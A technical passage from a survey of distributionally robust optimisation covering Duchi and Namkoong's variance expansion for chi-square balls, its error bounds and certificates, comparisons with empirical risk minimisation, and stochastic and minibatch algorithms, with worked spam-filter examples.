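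The formula holds up to ρ = 20 because low losses are common in this sample and so lie close to the average. If nine losses are 1 and the tenth is 0, the average is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the low loss is three standard deviations below the average. The formula then fails once ρ exceeds 0.56. At ρ = 1 it gives 1.034, but the robust risk is 1, the largest loss.

### How far the formula can be wrong

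Duchi and Namkoong's first theorem limits the error for losses that lie in an interval of length M:

max( 0, √(2ρs²/n) − 2Mρ/n ) ≤ R_n(θ) − ℓ̄ ≤ √(2ρs²/n).

The upper bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, and the lower bound follows from the condition on the weights. If the condition holds, the robust risk equals the upper bound. Otherwise, some loss is more than s/k below the average. No loss can be more than M below it, so s is less than k·M, and the penalty k·s is less than k²·M, which is 2Mρ/n. The lower bound is then zero, and the robust risk satisfies it because the ball contains the sample itself.

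In the example with nine losses of 1, this allows an error of up to 0.2, and the actual error is 0.034. The allowed error shrinks much faster than the penalty as the sample grows. For filter B, with 10,000 emails and ρ = 1.92, the penalty is 0.0078 and the allowed error is 0.0004.

The theorem's other part gives a probability, before anyone has seen the data, that the formula will be exact. It uses the true variance σ² of the loss. In the 2017 conference version of their paper, Duchi and Namkoong require

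n ≥ M²·max( 24ρ/σ², 16/σ², 1 ),

and the formula is then exact with probability at least 1 − exp(−nσ²/(36M²)). The required sample grows with ρ, as it must, since a large enough radius makes the formula fail on any sample whose losses vary. For filter B, with a true variance of 0.16 and ρ = 1.92, the theorem needs 288 emails. With 1,000 emails the guaranteed probability is 98.8 per cent.

These figures are very cautious for filter B. Its losses are all 0 or 1, and on 1,000 emails the formula would fail only if the filter got 997, 998 or 999 of them wrong. The theorem uses only the loss's range and variance, so it must also cover distributions in which very low losses are rare.

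### All models at once

Because training chooses θ from the data, these results have to hold for every θ at once. The two-sided bound does, since it is deterministic and holds for any n numbers in an interval of length M. The lowest robust risk and the lowest penalised average therefore differ by at most 2Mρ/n.

Exactness is harder to guarantee for all models together. A model whose loss has a high true variance may happen to show little variance in the sample, and the more models there are, the more likely this is for at least one of them. Duchi and Namkoong's second theorem deals with this by setting a threshold τ². With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t), the formula is exact for every model whose true variance is τ² or more, provided that M ≤ n and

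τ² ≥ 4ρM²/n + C·( 𝓡²·log³n + (M²/n)·(t + log log n) ).

Here C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the set of models. To compute 𝓡, each of n data points is given a random plus or minus sign. The strongest correlation, positive or negative, between the signs and any one model's losses is then averaged over the random signs. The theorem uses the largest value of this average over all choices of n data points. A flexible set of models can match almost any pattern of signs, so its complexity is high.

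The threshold's first term resembles the earlier condition that a sample variance of at least 2ρM²/n is always enough for exactness. The rest is an extra term that covers the possible gap between sample and true variance across all the models. Because the theorem leaves C unspecified, it shows how the threshold grows but not how large it is. For linear classifiers with Euclidean limits on the size of the parameters and the data, the extra term does not depend on the number of features. If the limit is instead on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, the extra term depends on the number of features d through log d. For a general model with d parameters, whose loss changes at a limited rate as they vary, the extra term is proportional to d·log³n/n.

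The conference version has explicit constants. It requires τ² ≥ 32ρM²/n, and the probability of failure is at most

N·exp( −n·t_n²/(2M²) ),

where t_n is slightly less than τ/2 and N is a covering number, here for an accuracy of τ/32 on every possible input. Take a thousand filters with losses between 0 and 1, 10,000 emails and ρ = 1.92. At the smallest permitted threshold, a variance of 0.0061, the bound on the failure probability is 0.48, which is of little use. Doubling the threshold reduces it to 0.0002. An all-or-nothing filter that is wrong on about 1.2 per cent of emails has a variance at the doubled threshold. For filters below it the formula may still be exact, and if it is not, the error is at most 0.0004.

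### Where the convexity comes from

The derivation also explains how a convex function can equal a non-convex one over much of its range. The robust risk is the largest weighted average of the losses under all three conditions, the third of which rules out negative weights. Without the third condition, the Cauchy–Schwarz maximum is attainable for every θ, and the largest weighted average is the penalised average. Requiring nonnegative weights keeps the robust risk convex and is the only reason the two objectives differ.

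In the earlier example, the loss is |θ − X| and the data are spread evenly over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At θ = 0 with k = 1, the penalised average is 1.95 and gives X = 0 a weight of −0.12. The robust risk at the same radius is 1.89, and its worst distribution gives X = 0 no weight, X = ±1 a weight of 0.06 each and X = ±2 a weight of 0.44 each. Whenever the formula fails, the worst weights are zero for losses below some threshold and increase linearly with the loss above it.

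With k = 2 the contrast is sharper, because the penalised average has its hump at θ = 0, where the robust risk has its only minimum. The corresponding radius is 2, just large enough for a distribution to put all its weight on any one of the five values, so the robust risk is the largest loss, 2 + |θ|.

If a point has a negative weight, reducing its loss makes the penalised average worse. Suppose all ten losses are 1, so that both objectives equal 1, and the loss on one email then falls to 0. With ρ = 1, the penalised average rises to 1.034 because the losses now vary, whereas the robust risk stays at 1. The robust risk can never rise when one loss falls and the others stay the same. This is a reason to prefer it where the two objectives differ, even apart from computation.

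### Why other divergences give the same first term

The chi-square divergence makes the algebra exact, but a small ball built from any smooth φ gives nearly the same result. Let 1 + h be the ratio of a point's new weight to its old one. For small h,

φ(1+h) ≈ φ(1) + φ′(1)·h + ½·φ″(1)·h².

The first term is zero by definition, and the second disappears on averaging because the weights still add up to one. What remains is φ″(1) times the chi-square function ½h². A small ball of radius ε is therefore almost the same as a chi-square ball of radius ε/φ″(1), and the worst case is

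mean + √( 2ε·Var / φ″(1) ),

plus an error that shrinks faster than √ε. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the approximation precise by showing that φ(1+√ε·h)/ε tends to ½·φ″(1)·h² as ε falls to zero, uniformly over any bounded range of h. Since φ″(1) is 1 for the chi-square divergence (with its factor of ½), for KL and for the Burg entropy behind Owen's method, all three give the penalty √(2ρ·Var/n) at radius ρ/n.

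Several researchers reached this conclusion from different directions, some of them before 2016. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, considered simulation models, such as a queue in which the assumed distribution of service times may be wrong. Lam asked how much the expected cost could change if the true distribution lay within KL divergence η of the assumed one. When the cost depends on many independent draws from the same distribution, as the hundredth customer's waiting time does, the search for the worst distribution is not a convex problem. Lam used the expansion to replace it with quantities that a simulation can estimate. For a cost that depends on a single draw, the worst case is

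mean + √(2η·Var) + η·κ₃/(3·Var) + terms of order η^(3/2),

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is positive when high costs form the longer tail.

*Robust Empirical Optimization is Almost the Same As Mean-Variance Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017; first drafted in April 2015) penalises the divergence instead of limiting it. The worst distribution maximises the expected loss minus the divergence divided by δ, so a larger δ means a weaker penalty. The expected loss under this distribution exceeds the mean by about δ·Var/φ″(1), and subtracting the penalty leaves half of that excess. Both amounts are proportional to the variance, whereas limiting the divergence adds a multiple of the standard deviation. *Worst-case sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) derives the square-root formula for a limit on the divergence, for any smooth φ.

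Duchi and colleagues proved the expansion for samples and every φ that has three derivatives near 1. They scale φ so that φ″(1) = 2, which makes their penalty √(ρ·Var/n). Their losses need only a finite variance, whereas Duchi and Namkoong's first theorem requires bounded losses. But their conclusion is weaker, because they show that the error multiplied by √n tends to zero with probability one and give no explicit bound on the error for a given n. They also prove that the error is uniformly small over a bounded set of parameters if the loss does not change too quickly with θ. At about the same time, Lam obtained a similar result for empirical likelihood, with convergence in probability.

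The expansion of Duchi and colleagues also holds for some dependent data, such as successive states of a stable random process. For such data, the penalty can no longer be interpreted as a confidence margin, because the error of an average also depends on correlations between successive losses, which the variance in the formula does not include.

### Where the choice of divergence matters

With the ten losses and ρ = 1, the robust risk is 0.579 for the chi-square divergence, 0.595 for KL and 0.610 for the Burg entropy. Lam's third term accounts for most of the gap between the chi-square and KL values. The third central moment of these losses is 0.096, so the term adds 0.020 to the chi-square value, giving 0.599. The chi-square divergence has no such term because its φ is exactly quadratic. With 1,000 losses in the same proportions, the three values are 0.4179, 0.4181 and 0.4183. The choice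 among these divergences therefore makes little difference at the radii meant to cover sampling error, unless the sample is small or the losses are very skewed.

The divergences behave differently at a large radius. Moving all the weight to the two large losses gives a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.61, so the KL robust risk reaches 1.2 at ρ = 16.1, compared with ρ = 20 for chi-square. The robust risk under Burg entropy never reaches 1.2, because reducing any weight to zero makes the divergence infinite.

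Total variation is an exception even at small radii, since φ(t) = ½|t−1| has a kink at 1 and so no second derivative there. For a reweighted sample and a radius ε of at most 1/n, Gotoh and colleagues find that the worst distribution moves weight ε from the lowest loss to the highest. Converted to this φ, their result is that the expected loss rises by ε times the range of the losses, whatever the other n−2 losses are. The increase is proportional to ε because moving twice as much weight doubles the total variation. Moving twice as much weight quadruples the chi-square divergence, which is why the increase for smooth divergences is proportional to √ε.

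Another exception is the set of distributions in which no weight exceeds (1+ε)/n. For small ε, the worst distribution takes weight from the lowest loss and spreads it over all the others. The penalty is then ε times the gap between the average and the lowest loss, so it measures spread only on the low-loss side. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a decision chosen to reduce this gap may have a longer tail of high losses, and may be less robust than the ERM solution when robustness is measured with a smooth divergence.

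## 2016 to 2019: when the robust estimator beats empirical risk minimisation, and what it costs

The variance expansion is useful only if minimising the robust risk produces better models. Duchi and Namkoong prove upper bounds on the resulting model's risk that are lower than common bounds for ERM when some good model's loss has low variance. They also construct a problem in which the robust estimator converges faster than ERM. But in smooth problems with few parameters and plenty of data, their asymptotic theory implies that the robust estimator is at best as good as ERM.

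### A computable limit on the true risk

Take N models whose losses lie in an interval of length M. Choose t ≥ log 12 and ρ ≥ 9t, and suppose that n ≥ 8M²/t. The third theorem in the paper then gives, for all N models at once and with probability at least 1 − 2(3N+1)e^(−t),

R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + 11Mρ/(3n).

Everything on the right-hand side is known after training, so the modeller can use it to certify a limit on the risk of whichever model training selected. If there are infinitely many models, N becomes the number of models needed to approximate every other model's losses on any 2n points to within ε, and the bound rises by slightly more than 2ε.

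The extra term is only of order 1/n because the penalty inside the robust risk is at least as large as the s/√n term in the empirical Bernstein bound if ρ is large enough. The rest of that bound and the error of the variance expansion are both of order 1/n.

The theorem also compares the model θ̂ that minimises the robust risk with every other model:

R(θ̂) ≤ min over θ of { R(θ) + 2√(2ρ·Var(θ)/n) } + 19Mρ/(3n),

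where Var(θ) is the true variance of the loss. Maurer and Pontil's guarantee for their variance penalty has the same form, but the robust estimator is one that a modeller can compute when the loss is convex. The factor of 2 covers both the penalty on θ and a sample average that happens to overstate R(θ). If some θ has both the lowest risk and zero variance, the excess risk of θ̂ is at most of order ρ/n.

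The certificate's constants are large. For filter A, which always loses 0.2, and the thousand all-or-nothing filters, 95 per cent confidence requires t = 11.7 and ρ = 105. The penalty is then 14.5·s/√n, compared with 4.6·s/√n in Maurer and Pontil's bound. With 10,000 emails, the certificate for filter A is 0.239, while Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 1,001 filters at once, gives 0.222. The certificate is tighter only beyond about 30,000 emails. With a million, it is 0.0004 above filter A's loss, compared with 0.0022 for Hoeffding's bound.

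### How ρ grows with the number of parameters

The value ρ = 1.92 is enough for one model chosen in advance, but a certificate for a whole class needs a larger one. For linear models with d parameters, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most

2·exp(c₁·d·log n − c₂·ρ),

with constants c₁ and c₂ that do not depend on the problem, so ρ has to be at least of order d·log n. Duchi and Namkoong also give an explicit choice,

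ρ = log(2/δ) + d·log(2nDL),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure, D is the largest distance between two parameter vectors, and L limits how quickly the loss changes with the parameters.

With 100 parameters, 10,000 emails, D·L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives ρ = 994. The radius ρ/n is then 0.099, not much smaller than the 0.125 that allowed the weight of filter B's errors to double. The last term of the guarantee, 19Mρ/(3n), is 0.63, so the guarantee is of little use for a loss between 0 and 1. This term falls to 0.01 only at about 900,000 emails. The formula's ρ is also too small for the theorem as stated, because the formula sets ρ equal to t and the theorem requires 9t. Multiplying ρ by nine satisfies the condition but weakens the bound further.

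Part of the problem is that a covering number counts every model in the class, including those whose losses are too high to compete. The fourth theorem in the paper replaces it with a localised version of Rademacher complexity, which at level r allows only losses whose mean square is at most r, after scaling them down if necessary. It shrinks as r falls, and the level r* at which it equals r measures the effective size of the class. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the certificate then holds in a modified form if

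ρ ≥ 144·n·r* + 360·M·( t + log⌈log(n/t)⌉ ),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

Localisation changes little for bounded classes with d parameters of the usual kind (strictly, of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d), where n·r* is of order d·log(n/d). It helps for some infinite-dimensional classes, such as the very smooth functions generated by a Gaussian kernel. The logarithm of the covering number for these functions grows at least exponentially with the number of input variables. Localisation reduces the required ρ to order √(log n). For functions of one variable with a limited slope, ρ must grow like n^(1/3), so the penalty on the standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

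The modified certificate multiplies the whole robust risk by 1 + 2√(2ρ/n). This adds 0.4·√(2ρ/n) to the bound for filter A, even though filter A's loss never varies. Duchi and Namkoong respond that the factor is negligible where the variance is large compared with the mean, which is where one would expect a variance penalty to help. The explicit constants are again large. With 10,000 points, M = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone requires ρ to be about 1,870.

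### A comparison of upper bounds

Bounds for ERM often rely on the fact that a loss between 0 and M has a variance of at most M times its mean. They typically have the form

R(θ_ERM) ≤ R(θ*) + C·√( K·M·R(θ*)/n ) + C·K·M/n,

where θ* is the best model, K measures the complexity of the class and C is a constant. If R(θ*) = 0, the middle term disappears and ERM achieves a rate of about 1/n. The robust bound contains the variance of θ* in place of M·R(θ*). It therefore gives about the same rate whenever the best model has a constant loss, even if that loss is not zero.

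In least-absolute-deviation regression, which minimises the average of |y − θ·x|, M·R(θ*) can be much larger than the variance. Suppose y = θ*·x + ε, with noise ε uniform between −B and B. The best risk, R(θ*), is B/2 and the variance of the loss at θ* is B²/12, but M is DL + B, where L now limits the length of x. If B = 1 and DL = 99, M·R(θ*) is 50 and the variance is 0.083. After taking square roots, the main term for ERM is about 24 times that for the robust estimator, if K and ρ are equal.

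This example gives no evidence that the robust estimator would predict better, because it compares upper bounds and the ERM bound is very loose here. Averaging over the noise smooths out the corner in the absolute value, so the risk is quadratic near θ*. Standard large-sample theory then gives ERM an expected excess risk of about dB/(2n), provided no feature is a linear combination of the others. With 10 features and 10,000 observations, that is 0.0005. At the same sample size, with C = 1 and K = ρ = d·log n, the main term is 0.68 in the ERM bound and 0.03 in the robust one.

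### A median that ERM gets wrong

A stronger comparison needs a lower bound on ERM's error. Duchi and Namkoong obtain one from the problem of estimating the median of a variable X that equals 1 or −1 with probability (1−δ)/2 each, and 0 with probability δ. The loss is |θ − X| − |X|, with θ between −1 and 1. Subtracting |X| doesn't change which θ ERM chooses, but it makes the loss at θ = 0 zero for every X. The risk is δ|θ|, so the best θ is 0.

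ERM returns 1 if more than half of the sample equals 1, and −1 if more than half equals −1. With δ = 1/√n, zeros are rare enough that chance often produces such a majority. For n ≥ 20, the probability that ERM has an excess risk of at least 1/√n is at least 0.088, and this lower limit rises towards 0.32 as n grows. For the robust estimator with ρ = 3·log n, Duchi and Namkoong state that the excess risk is at most

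45·log n / n

with probability at least 1 − 4/n. Apart from the logarithm, this is the square of ERM's rate.

The robust bound falls below 1/√n only beyond roughly 330,000 observations. It therefore shows that the two methods have different rates, but not that they perform differently on samples of ordinary size. The 330,000 figure also assumes ρ = t. The theorem requires ρ = 9t, which raises the constant in the bound to about 400 and the crossover to around 50 million observations.

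The robust estimator does much better in this problem than its bound guarantees. For θ between 0 and 1, the loss is −θ if X = 1 and θ otherwise, so the robust risk is a constant times θ and its minimum is at 0 or 1. The estimator returns 1 only if every distribution in the ball gives X = 1 a probability above one half. With 100 observations, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.92, it returns a wrong answer in about 0.4 per cent of samples, compared with about 27 per cent for ERM. The robust estimator therefore beats ERM at small n in this problem, and the very large crossover comes from the proof.

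Ordinary regularisation, which pulls θ towards zero, would also succeed here, but only because the answer is zero. If every data point increases by 5, regularisation pulls θ away from the answer. The robust estimate also increases by 5, if the range allowed for θ moves with the data. For linear models without limits on the parameters, the robust estimator also gives equivalent predictions after any invertible linear change of the features, such as a change of units.

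The example works because the best θ is also the one whose loss has no variance. More generally, the modeller could make the best model's loss constant by subtracting it from every model's loss, but that requires knowing the best model. Duchi and Namkoong call this setting contrived.

In another of their examples, X is 1 with probability (1+δ)/2 and −1 otherwise, and the loss is |θ − X|. The best θ is now 1, with a risk of 1−δ, while the loss at θ = 0 is always 1. With δ = 1/√n, ERM returns −1 about 16 per cent of the time, for an excess risk of 2δ. The robust estimator very probably returns a value between 0 and 1, for an excess risk of at most δ. Duchi and Namkoong present the robust estimator as more cautious, because large losses are less frequent.

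On average, however, the robust estimator's caution makes it perform worse than ERM here, because the safe choice is no longer the best one, as it was in the previous example. In large samples with ρ = 1.92, the robust estimator returns 0 about 83 per cent of the time and the correct answer only 17 per cent of the time. Its average excess risk is 0.83δ, compared with 0.32δ for ERM.

### Fast rates under curvature

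In many problems the risk rises steadily as θ moves away from the best value θ*, and ERM then converges faster than 1/√n. Adding a penalty of order 1/√n preserves this faster rate, because only differences in the penalty affect the choice of θ, and near θ* these are small. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L, moving a distance r from θ* changes the standard deviation of the loss by at most L·r, so it reduces the penalty by at most L·r·√(2ρ/n). If the risk rises by at least λr², the move can lower the sum of risk and penalty only if r is at most L·√(2ρ/n)/λ. The increase in risk is then at most 2ρL²/(λn), which is of order 1/n.

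The fifth theorem makes this rigorous for convex losses and a risk that rises at least like λr^γ, for any γ > 1. With a unique best θ in d dimensions, the excess risk is at most of order

(L^γ/λ)^(1/(γ−1)) · ( (d·log(n/d) + t + ρ)/n )^( γ/(2(γ−1)) )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). For γ = 2 the exponent is 1, and for a flatter risk with γ = 4 it is ⅔. As long as ρ is at most of order d·log(n/d), the rate matches the usual one for ERM. A larger ρ can slow convergence.

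### The asymptotic bias

Equal rates still allow one estimator to have several times the excess risk of the other. The sixth theorem finds the difference for smooth losses and a fixed ρ. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at θ*, and let ḡ be the average gradient of the loss at θ* over the sample. At the minimum of the robust risk its gradient is zero, which for large n means

0 ≈ ḡ + H·(θ̂ − θ*) + √(2ρ/n)·b.

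Here b is the gradient of the loss's standard deviation,

b = Cov(∇ℓ, ℓ) / √Var(ℓ),

taken at θ*. Solving for θ̂ gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ − √(2ρ/n)·H⁻¹b.

The first term is ERM's random error. The second is a systematic shift towards parameters with lower variance. The shift shrinks at the same rate as the random error, so a larger sample does not reduce it relative to that error. Duchi and Namkoong's published theorem omits H⁻¹ from the shift, although the preceding line of their proof implies it. The shift is zero under the same conditions with or without H⁻¹.

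The shift adds ρ·bᵀH⁻¹b/n to the expected excess risk. This term cannot be negative, so in this setting the robust estimator is never better than ERM to first order. Any gain must come from problems outside this setting, such as those with kinks, very flat risks or too little data for the approximation to hold.

Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the modeller estimates the mean with the loss ½(θ−X)². The longest waits have the largest losses, so the worst-case distribution gives them extra weight and the estimate rises. Here H = 1 and b = −0.71. With ρ = 1.92 and 100 observations, the estimate is too high by about 0.14 on average. ERM's expected excess risk is 0.005 and the shift adds nearly 0.01, so the total almost triples. At ρ = 10, the total would be eleven times ERM's. If ρ grows like d·log n, as the certificate for every model requires, the shift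 becomes much larger than the random error as n grows, unless b is zero.

For a symmetric distribution the shift disappears, because overestimates and underestimates produce equally large losses. It also disappears in linear regression with squared loss, if the linear model is correct and the noise is normal. The gradient at θ* is −εx and the loss is ½ε², so their covariance is proportional to E[ε³x], which is zero because the noise is symmetric. The robust estimator is then as efficient as ERM to first order, which Duchi and Namkoong found somewhat surprising. If the noise is skewed but independent of the features, and the model has an intercept, then by the formula with H⁻¹ only the intercept shifts, and the slopes remain unbiased to first order.

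### Confidence intervals for the lowest achievable risk

A modeller may want to know how low the risk could be with this class of models, for instance to decide whether to collect new features. This minimum risk, R(θ*), is a single number, and Duchi and colleagues show that an interval for it does not need a ρ that grows with the number of parameters. The upper end, u_n, is the minimum over θ of the robust risk. The lower end, l_n, is the lowest expected loss over all θ and all distributions in the ball.

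Suppose that the data are independent, the parameters lie in a bounded set, the loss has a finite variance and does not change too quickly with θ, and θ* is unique. With ρ = 1.92, the probability that the interval from l_n to u_n contains R(θ*) then tends to 95 per cent. A one-sided upper limit can use a smaller radius because it only has to allow for errors in one direction. Duchi and colleagues choose 2.71 in their scaling, which is ρ ≈ 1.35 when the chi-square divergence includes the factor of ½. The penalty is then 1.645 standard errors. If a trained filter minimises the robust risk and its losses on 10,000 emails have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the upper limit is 0.2066.

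Even for a convex loss, computing the lower end l_n is usually a non-convex problem, because it requires minimising over θ and the distribution together. Duchi and colleagues instead fit θ by ERM and then find the lowest expected loss of that model over the ball, which gives the same coverage in large samples when θ* is unique. The classical normal approximation also gives an interval for R(θ*), but it needs a separate variance estimate, whereas the robust interval adjusts to the variance automatically. With a non-negative loss, neither end of the robust interval can be below zero.

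These limits apply to the risk of the best model, which is never higher than that of the trained model. In the smooth setting of the bias theorem, the trained model's excess risk is of order 1/n. This is small compared with the width of the interval, so u_n also approximately covers the trained model's risk. The argument assumes that d stays fixed as n grows, so it gives no assurance when the model has nearly as many parameters as there are data points.

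Coverage also depends on whether the lowest-risk model is unique. Suppose several models share the lowest risk, with independent errors of equal variance. Since u_n is the lowest of their upper limits, it covers R(θ*) only if they all do. The coverage of a nominal 95 per cent limit falls to about 90 per cent for two models and about 60 per cent for ten. Duchi and colleagues give the exact large-sample coverage for any set of equally good models, but it depends on correlations that are hard to evaluate in practice. A small ρ is therefore least reliable when many candidates are about equally good, which is also when selecting a model that did well by chance does the most damage.

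Dependence between successive data points can also reduce coverage. If the correlation between losses is ½ for neighbours and halves with each further step, the true variance of the average is about three times what it would be under independence, and coverage falls from 95 to 74 per cent. Duchi and colleagues correct this by dividing the data into a few consecutive blocks and computing an upper limit in each. They then set the final margin using the spread of these limits and Student's t-distribution.

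### What later theory changes

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish two ways to justify an ambiguity set. One is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, so that the worst-case risk over the set bounds the true risk of every model. A φ-divergence ball around the sample can do this usefully only for discrete distributions. A Wasserstein ball can do it in general, but with more than two variables its radius can shrink no faster than n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is here the number of variables in each data point. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

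Duchi and Namkoong instead use a small ball as variance regularisation. This gives a margin of order 1/√n for any number of variables. However, Liu and colleagues point out that its guarantees typically need limits on the complexity of the model class, as ERM's do. The ball alone does not prevent overfitting in a class so flexible that some model has a low loss on every sampled point.

They then consider methods that use the sample to predict the expected loss of every possible decision, and set a stricter requirement than 95 per cent confidence. The probability that any of these predictions is too low must fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), where n is the sample size and r > 0 is chosen. If the data can take only finitely many values, the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball is the least conservative prediction that meets this requirement and a mild continuity condition. Every other method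 that meets both conditions predicts a loss at least as high for every decision and every sample.

This optimality result is for KL and does not carry over to chi-square, because a fixed r requires a ball that does not shrink as n grows.

When the data can take infinitely many values, even the KL ball can fail. Liu and colleagues construct a counterexample with a continuous loss, using a generalisation of the fact that sin 1, sin 2, sin 3, … come arbitrarily close to every number between −1 and 1. They restore the guarantee by combining the KL divergence with a small Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which lets the ambiguity set shift data points slightly as well as reweight them. This smoothed method needs almost no assumptions about the loss beyond technical ones, but the data must lie in a bounded region. They find that the smoothed problems are no harder to solve than ordinary φ-divergence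 or Wasserstein ones.

This is further reason to use a robust risk to predict future loss, but it does not show that minimising the robust risk selects a better model than ERM. The least conservative prediction is the lowest one that still meets the safety requirement, and the model that minimises this prediction may have a higher true risk than the ERM model.

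## 2016 to 2020: algorithms for the robust objective and the first experiments

Theory does not establish whether minimising the robust risk gives better models in practice. Testing this requires an algorithm that can handle many parameters and examples, but general-purpose cone solvers become slow when there are thousands of both. For their experiments, Duchi and Namkoong used ordinary gradient descent with one extra computation at each step.

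### Gradient descent with worst-case weights

Let p_i* be the weights of the worst distribution in the ball at the current θ. The gradient of the robust risk is then

∇R_n(θ) = Σ p_i*·∇ℓ(θ;X_i).

The weights depend on θ, but this dependence adds nothing to the gradient because the weights already maximise the weighted loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it. Each step therefore looks like an ERM step in which some examples count more than others. With the ten losses used earlier and ρ = 1, each of the two badly classified emails counts 2.4 times as much as each of the others.

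The formula applies only when a single set of weights attains the worst case. Duchi and Namkoong state that the worst-case weights are unique whenever the losses vary, but the radius must also be small enough to restrict the weights. With the ten losses and ρ = 45, every way of dividing the weight between the two large losses attains the worst case, so the robust risk can have a kink there.

To find the weights, one only has to find the threshold η below which losses get no weight:

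p_i* = (ℓ_i − η)₊ / Σ_j (ℓ_j − η)₊.

Raising η concentrates the weight on the largest losses and so increases the chi-square divergence from the sample. The right η makes the divergence equal ρ/n, and bisection finds it. Duchi and Namkoong search over the multiplier λ of the divergence constraint, which determines η. They first sort the losses, in about n·log n operations, and store running sums of the losses and of their squares. Each trial value of λ then takes about log n operations, because the stored sums give the divergence once the program has located the threshold in the sorted list. For a million examples, sorting takes roughly 20 million comparisons, which is little work compared with computing a million gradients in thousands of dimensions.

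### The dual form

The threshold also appears in the dual of the robust risk. Ben-Tal and colleagues' upper bound has two free numbers, η and λ. For the chi-square divergence, one can write η + λ in place of the old η and carry out the minimisation over λ by hand, which leaves

R_n(θ) = inf over η of { √(1 + 2ρ/n) · √( (1/n)·Σ (ℓ_i − η)₊² ) + η }.

For the ten losses and ρ = 1, the first factor is √1.2, or 1.095. The minimum is at η = −0.494, where the mean of the squares is 0.96. The value is 1.095 × 0.980 − 0.494 = 0.579, which agrees with the earlier calculation. The threshold also reproduces the weights of 0.078 and 0.189.

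When no loss is below the threshold, the variance formula is exact and η equals ℓ̄ − s/k, where k = √(2ρ/n) as before.

### Why plain stochastic gradients fail on the dual

Gradient descent needs the gradient of every example at every step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of one randomly drawn example. This works for ERM because the gradient of a random example is, on average, the gradient of the whole objective. The dual above contains the square root of an average over examples, so estimating its gradient from one random example gives the wrong answer on average.

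Keeping λ as a variable removes the square root. The contribution of one example is then

(ℓ_i − η)₊² / (2λ) + λ·(ρ/n + ½) + η,

and the objective is the average of these contributions. But the gradients explode as λ approaches zero. If a loss is 1 above the threshold and λ = 0.01, the derivative with respect to λ is about −5,000. Small values of λ are not a remote possibility, because the best λ is s/k when the variance formula is exact, and s is small for a model that fits every example about equally well.

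*Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (Namkoong and Duchi, 2016) reports that SGD failed to optimise this dual in extensive simulations, which the paper omits. Keeping λ above a lower limit that shrinks during training did not help either.

### A game between parameters and weights

Their alternative keeps the weights as variables and treats training as a game. One player chooses θ to make the weighted loss small, and the other chooses the weights p to make it large. Each round has three steps:

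1. Draw one example i, with probability p_i.
2. Move θ a little against the gradient of that example's loss. Because harder examples come up more often, this is on average the weighted gradient.
3. Estimate the losses of all n examples by ℓ_i/p_i for the example drawn and zero for the rest, which is correct on average. Raise the weights in the direction of this estimate, and then return them to the nearest point of the ball.

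The estimate in the third step is very noisy if some weights are tiny. An example with a loss of 0.5 and a weight of 0.0001 gives an estimate of 5,000. For the chi-square divergence, Namkoong and Duchi therefore set a minimum weight. They also don't require the weights to add up to one, and instead normalise them when drawing an example.

Returning to the ball changes all n weights, and rewriting each one would make a round as slow as a full pass through the data. Apart from those at the minimum, the weights all change by the same factor and shift, so the program can store these two numbers instead. It keeps the weights in a balanced search tree, where each node records sums over the branches below it. Each round then takes one gradient computation plus about log n operations.

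The method needs at most on the order of (D²L² + ρ)/ε² rounds to come within ε of the lowest robust risk. Here D is the size of the parameter set and L is a bound on how quickly the loss changes. SGD for ERM needs about D²L²/ε² rounds. For the small ρ needed to cover sampling error, robust training should therefore take little more computation than ordinary training.

On a synthetic problem with 2,000 examples and 500 features, a commercial cone solver gave accurate answers but scaled poorly, and gradient descent did quite well. On 723,969 Reuters news articles, the game quickly reached a relative error of about 2 per cent, while gradient descent took longer but found a lower objective value. The difference may not matter for prediction, since sampling error limits how useful a very precise minimum can be.

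Namkoong and Duchi also trained a model to predict income from census data, with ρ = 2.71. This value gives a 95 per cent upper limit when the divergence is defined without the factor of ½. Their algorithm includes that factor, so the margin is 2.33 standard errors, which corresponds to 99 per cent.

### Why a minibatch underestimates the worst case

Most large-scale training uses minibatches, small random sets of examples redrawn at each step. The simplest robust version computes the worst-case weights within each minibatch and takes the weighted gradient. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) analyse this method in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

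Suppose a large dataset has the same proportions as the ten losses, with 80 per cent at 0.2 and 20 per cent at 1.2, and the radius is 0.1. The robust risk of the full dataset is 0.579. A single example cannot be reweighted, so the robust risk of a minibatch of one is its loss, and the average over minibatches is the mean of 0.4. The average rises to 0.472 with two examples per minibatch, 0.558 with ten and 0.577 with a hundred.

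The dual is the minimum over η and λ of an average over examples. Fitting η and λ separately to each minibatch gives a value no higher than the best pair for the whole dataset would give on that minibatch, so the average over minibatches cannot exceed the robust risk.

The minibatch gradient is nevertheless an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a surrogate, the average robust risk of a minibatch of that size, and SGD minimises this surrogate. If the surrogate is within ε/2 of the robust risk for every θ, then a θ that nearly minimises one also nearly minimises the other. Levy and colleagues bound the gap for three objectives: the chi-square ball with a fixed radius r, a version that replaces the limit on the divergence with a penalty of λ per unit of divergence, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

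| Objective | Bias of a minibatch of size m | Gradients needed for accuracy ε | Lower limit for any such method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | 1/√(αm) | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
| Chi-square penalty λ | 1/(λm) | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
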